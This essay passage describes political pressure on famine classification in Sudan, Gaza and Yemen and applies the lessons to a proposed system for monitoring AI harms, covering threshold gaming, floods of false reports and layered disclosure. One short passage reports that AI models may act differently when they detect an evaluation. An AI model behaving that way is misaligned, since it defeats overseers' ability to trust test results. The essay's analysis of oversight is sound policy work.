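The IPC still published the report the day after the withdrawal. It found famine in five areas and projected that it would spread to five more by May. Aid workers seem to have suffered because of the earlier finding on Zamzam. In the four months after it, the backlog of visa applications from charities' staff grew sharply and the share approved fell. One senior aid official said the government had told organisations not to expect visas if they kept working in Darfur.

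The IPC has continued to analyse Sudan without the government's lead. It confirmed famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025, according to the Food Security Portal. In spring 2026, 25 experts analysed the country remotely. The resulting snapshot, the IPC's *Sudan* (2026), states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of stakeholders in Sudan. It put 19.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse and found 14 areas at risk of famine, but none in famine.

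Conditions in El Fasher and Kadugli had improved largely because starving people had moved elsewhere. In Um Baru, in North Darfur, surveyors had found 52.9% of young children acutely malnourished, far above the famine threshold, but fighting left analysts with little other data. The IPC could make projections for only 56 of 195 areas, and for 24 of those it had to infer conditions from places nearby.

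The projection also assumed average or better rain. In October an alert with the same short title, the IPC's *Sudan* (2026), reported failed crops and severe drought across more than half the country. A month later the politician Yasir Arman claimed that both sides in the war were hiding an imminent famine, according to *Sudan Leader Claims War Sides Hide Famine* (Ncube, 2026). Arman has political interests too, and outsiders have too little data from the worst areas to confirm his claim or rule it out.

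### Gaza and the withdrawn alert

The IPC had no analysts in Gaza when the war began in October 2023, so it set up a group led by its own staff. Some members worked for aid organisations there, and the IPC feared that Israel could target them. They met by video with their cameras off, under names such as "Analyst 1".

In October 2024 this group reported that acute malnutrition was ten times higher than before the war but still below the famine threshold. The measurements dated from August and September, before Israel's attacks in the north intensified, and health workers could not return to take new ones. In November FEWS NET issued its own warning, reproduced by the Food Security Portal, that famine would become the most likely outcome in North Gaza unless much more food got in. In a second warning, on 23 December, it said that people there had very probably passed the famine thresholds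 for food and malnutrition, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction Of US Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024).

Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the second alert irresponsible and its data outdated. USAID, which funded FEWS NET, asked the network to retract the alert, and it did. *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) reports that USAID said it had pointed out discrepancies in the population figures before publication and that FEWS NET had gone ahead without resolving them. It also reports that Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, thought the retraction looked like political interference.

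The argument over population mattered less than it seemed. Estimates had put 65,000 to 75,000 people in the area, and Lew pointed out that many might have fled, but FEWS NET had written that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 remained. It expected between 2 and 15 deaths a day at some point from January to March. That range matches the famine threshold of 2 deaths a day per 10,000 people, which is 2 a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in one of 75,000. A smaller population would therefore mean fewer deaths but not necessarily a lower death rate.

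Population could still affect the finding in another way, because the same few truckloads of food provide more per person when there are fewer people. USAID had a legitimate technical question. But it was part of a government that was arming Israel, and it used its power as the funder to remove the alert when it could have published its criticism alongside the alert.

Eight months later, in August 2025, FEWS NET and the IPC jointly classified current or projected famine in three of Gaza's governorates, and the Famine Review Committee independently reviewed the result (FEWS NET, 2025). This meant that no single funder could have withdrawn the classification.

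Israel's foreign ministry objected that the IPC had halved its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% just for Gaza. This was wrong, because 15% was already the threshold for arm measurements. Masri and colleagues had mentioned it in connection with Zamzam in December 2024.

More food entered Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire, and by December the IPC found no part of the territory in famine, according to the UN (2025). In July 2026 the IPC reported that about 1.2 million people, 59% of those assessed, had faced acute food insecurity from April to June. It projected that this number would exceed 1.4 million by the end of the year.

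COGAT, the Israeli body that oversees aid to Gaza, rejected these figures too. Halabi (2026), in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, sets out its case. COGAT accused the IPC of flawed methods and systematic bias, and said the analysts had ignored Israel's data and published without contacting Israeli officials. It said that 1.8 million tons of food had entered Gaza since the ceasefire, three times what the World Food Programme considers necessary, and that market prices had fallen by 72%. It also accused Hamas of seizing aid.

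COGAT counts what crosses the border, while the IPC tries to establish what families eat, so both could be roughly right. But 1.8 million tons for 2.1 million people over nine months is about 3 kilograms per person per day, far more than anyone eats. Either much of it never became household meals or the total is too high. Cheaper food is also of limited use to a family that has lost its income.

The complaint about procedure is more reasonable. If the IPC did ignore Israel's data, it could easily have published the data and explained how much weight it gave them. But the charge that the IPC had decided its conclusion in advance doesn't fit its record well. It had already stepped back from a projection of famine in June 2024, and it lifted its 2025 famine classification within four months. In July 2026 it credited the improvement partly to Israel letting in more aid, according to Arab News'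 *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026).

### Pressure in both directions

Sudan and Israel both wanted less alarming findings, while Houthi rebels in northern Yemen wanted more alarming ones. Masri and colleagues' sources say that in 2023 the Houthis chose the data collectors, then threatened members of the IPC's working group who would not classify urban areas as emergencies. An IPC team from outside the country found that the data overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish the Houthi analysis, and it withheld its own for security reasons, so Yemenis who really were hungry had no published assessment. The Houthis deny making threats and say the World Food Programme chose half of the data collectors.

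In 2021, the IPC found more than 350,000 people in Phase 5 in Tigray, and Ethiopia's government then stopped working with it. In Myanmar, the military junta warned aid workers not to release data on hunger, and the IPC took its assessment offline to protect researchers. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US disaster aid official, told Reuters that giving governments a role in the IPC's work "inadvertently gives a veto" to any warring party that does not want a famine declared.

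Maxwell and Hailey had documented this pattern earlier in *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies*. Drawing on six case studies, they concluded that famine analysis will never be free of political influence. They found that aid agencies, donors and local leaders distort it, as do governments and armed groups. They distinguish pressure on data collection from pressure on analysis. In Sudan, for example, roadblocks stopped surveys, and the working group left out results surveyors had already obtained. Analysts who look only for errors in the data they have would miss both. Maxwell and Hailey note that famine analysts pay little attention to which data are missing, and why.

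### An attacker can read the bulletin

The parties to these wars interfered with surveys, meetings and reports, but they could not change the signs of hunger. A starving child loses weight whether or not the IPC publishes its threshold. The IPC's reports have no effect on drought. An army can use the IPC's map to tighten a siege, but it can't make people starve in a way that the indicators miss.

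Fraud gangs can read the system's public bulletins and change their methods to avoid detection. Suppose a bulletin explains that banks in one country identify voice-cloning fraud by looking for transfers above €5,000 made soon after a phone call. Gangs that were carrying out 1,000 successful scams a month move 600 of them to smaller payments, where the banks identify only one in ten. The monthly count falls from 1,000 to 460, although just as many pensioners are losing money. The country might move to a less severe phase, and officials might wrongly credit the warning.

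Some evidence suggests that such changes take little effort. Atherton describes scam videos for medical products that use much the same template from Albania to Bulgaria, with the face of a doctor or presenter known in each country. Atherton also records Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese AI developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy services, which hide where traffic comes from, to copy Claude's abilities. These cases show that people who wanted to change methods could do so quickly, but neither proves that anyone did so because of public monitoring. A state running an influence campaign would have more money and patience than most gangs.

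Measures of outcomes are less vulnerable to this than measures of methods. A survey that asks pensioners how much they lost to any kind of deception would still count the smaller payments, but its total would not show how much of the fraud involved AI.

Test results can also mislead because models may behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

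### Firms close to a threshold

A company can keep its figures down without lying by defining harm narrowly, searching for it half-heartedly, or taking its time to establish the cause. In the EU, the duty to report harm from a high-risk system depends on finding a likely link between the system and the harm, so a slow investigation can postpone the report. The "single incident" wording in SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to describe one wave of harm as separate events.

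A small change in definition can lower a country's phase. In the invented deepfake example, 1,200 people were in Phase 4 or worse and the threshold was 1,000. If platforms relabelled 250 cases of blackmail as ordinary harassment, the count would fall to 950 and the country would drop to Phase 2, though no victim would be better off.

Analysts could look for an unusually large number of figures just below a threshold, as Michelson and colleagues did for the IPC. But that study had 9,394 assessments, while five companies reporting every month would produce only 60 figures a year, probably too few to reveal anything but blatant cheating. A more practical rule would require companies to announce any change in a definition before it takes effect and to run the old and new versions together for a while, as with a new detector.

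Companies might also want to over-report harms, though less often. A developer could exaggerate a danger that only it claims to have a product to solve, or one that would justify rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Houthi case shows why analysts should ask who gains from a high figure as well as a low one.

### Floods of false reports

Open submissions allow the AI Incident Database to include harms that large newspapers ignore, but someone could also send it thousands of false reports. The sender might be a rival firm, an investor betting against a company's shares, or a government that wants another country's products to look dangerous. Someone could also send false reports to make a true one hard to find.

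The database's editors would probably catch most crude fakes, but a large number of them could take up more time than the editors have. At ten minutes each, 5,000 reports would take one editor about 20 weeks of full-time work to check.

The tools for such a campaign already exist, and Atherton's entries include several:

- a bot that reportedly used OpenAI's models to write spam for website contact forms;
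- a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles, with faces apparently made by AI, that promoted a Bulgarian party's posts before an election;
- a fabricated screenshot of text messages that reportedly put a woman in Florida in jail.

A volunteer editor has little chance of spotting every fabricated screenshot if one can mislead a court. A network of fake news sites could also try to plant false events in the OECD's automated monitor, much as the Pravda network tried to plant propaganda in AI training data.

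The database could ask unknown submitters for more evidence, or put their reports in a slower queue. Both measures would also deter honest people, especially victims who have no lawyer and don't write in English. For a population phase, the better protection is to give open reports little weight in the count and use them mainly as leads. A random survey is much harder to flood, because the surveyors choose whom to ask.

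### When the finding itself is dangerous

Public warnings about some AI harms could help the people who cause them, whereas publishing a famine map rarely makes hunger worse. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, about weaknesses they had found in the methods that keep data secret. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

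A full account would help banks and hospitals decide what to replace, but attackers could also use it to find targets. Even a bare announcement helps attackers a little, because they learn that searching is worthwhile. But if the companies had said nothing, only a small circle of people could have begun to prepare.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but their statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. It follows that secrecy is useful only for a limited time, because once others find the same weakness, keeping it quiet mainly harms the people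 who have not been able to protect themselves.

The standard compromise in software security is for researchers to tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed time, often 90 days. This works less well here because replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years.

An AI monitoring group could release such a finding in layers. The public bulletin would give the phase, the people affected and what they should do. The technical details would go only to those who can fix the problem. An independent reviewer would see everything. The secrecy would end after, say, six months unless the reviewer renewed it.

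Restricted release prevents readers from checking claims whose evidence is withheld. At present the public has only the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. Companies would also be tempted to call embarrassing facts a security matter. The restriction should therefore cover only details that would help someone carry out an attack. Figures on how many people have become dependent on a chatbot, or have lost money to cloned voices, would not help an attacker and should be published.

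### Other defences and their costs

Combining indicators makes a phase harder to manipulate, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose a phase depends on three indicators, and an interested party has an independent 20% chance of corrupting each one.

| Rule for reaching the phase | Chance of hiding a real crisis | Chance of faking one |
|---|---|---|
| All three indicators must pass | 49% | 1% |
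| Any two must pass | 10% | 10% |
| Any one is enough | 1% | 49% |

Requiring all three indicators protects against false alarms, but it also means someone can hide a crisis by spoiling only one. A government could, for instance, stop anyone from counting deaths. The IPC's "reasonable evidence" label works somewhat like the middle row. Requiring every indicator would be a poor rule for AI harms, because companies mostly want low figures. In reality the chances are not independent, and one company may control two of the three indicators.

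Sources are independent only if different people control them. In Zamzam, the Famine Review Committee could use MSF's survey and Reuters' analysis of graves from satellite images, and the government controlled neither. Remote evidence can mislead too. In Ferris's *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, a FEWS NET engineer describes satellite data that seemed to show whole herds had died, when the satellite had passed at midday while the animals were under trees. For fraud, banks, police and a household survey would make a reasonable set of independent sources. Three newspapers quoting the same company statement would count as one source.

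Random audits would make it riskier for a company to hide harm. If an honest report would cost a company $10 million in sales and the fine for hiding the harm is $50 million, hiding it pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If an audit finds hidden harm only half the time, auditors have to check more than 40% of companies in each period. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so on these figures no number of audits would be enough unless customers or investors also punished the company. Auditors would also need to read samples of private conversations, which many users would dislike for good reason.

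Some of the best evidence will come from employees and contractors, who need protection if they report. In Gaza, an organiser who knew the numbered analysts' identities let them into the meeting, and the others saw only their numbers. An AI group could similarly let a trusted intermediary check that a source works for a company and pass on the evidence without the name. But the group's analysts couldn't judge the source's motives, and in a small team the company may guess who the source is. Protected reports are probably best used to decide where to send auditors.

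Independent review worked fairly well in Sudan, where the committee noticed the missing malnutrition data, but it was slow. In November 2024 the IPC announced that its own experts would take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if evidence pointed to famine and the government was interfering or causing delay. An AI group could adopt the same rule for any ministry or company that delayed a classification. The group would need money from several sources, so that no single funder could have a finding taken down. It should also leave disputed reports online with the objections attached. If the Gaza alert had been left up this way instead of withdrawn, readers could have judged the argument about population themselves.
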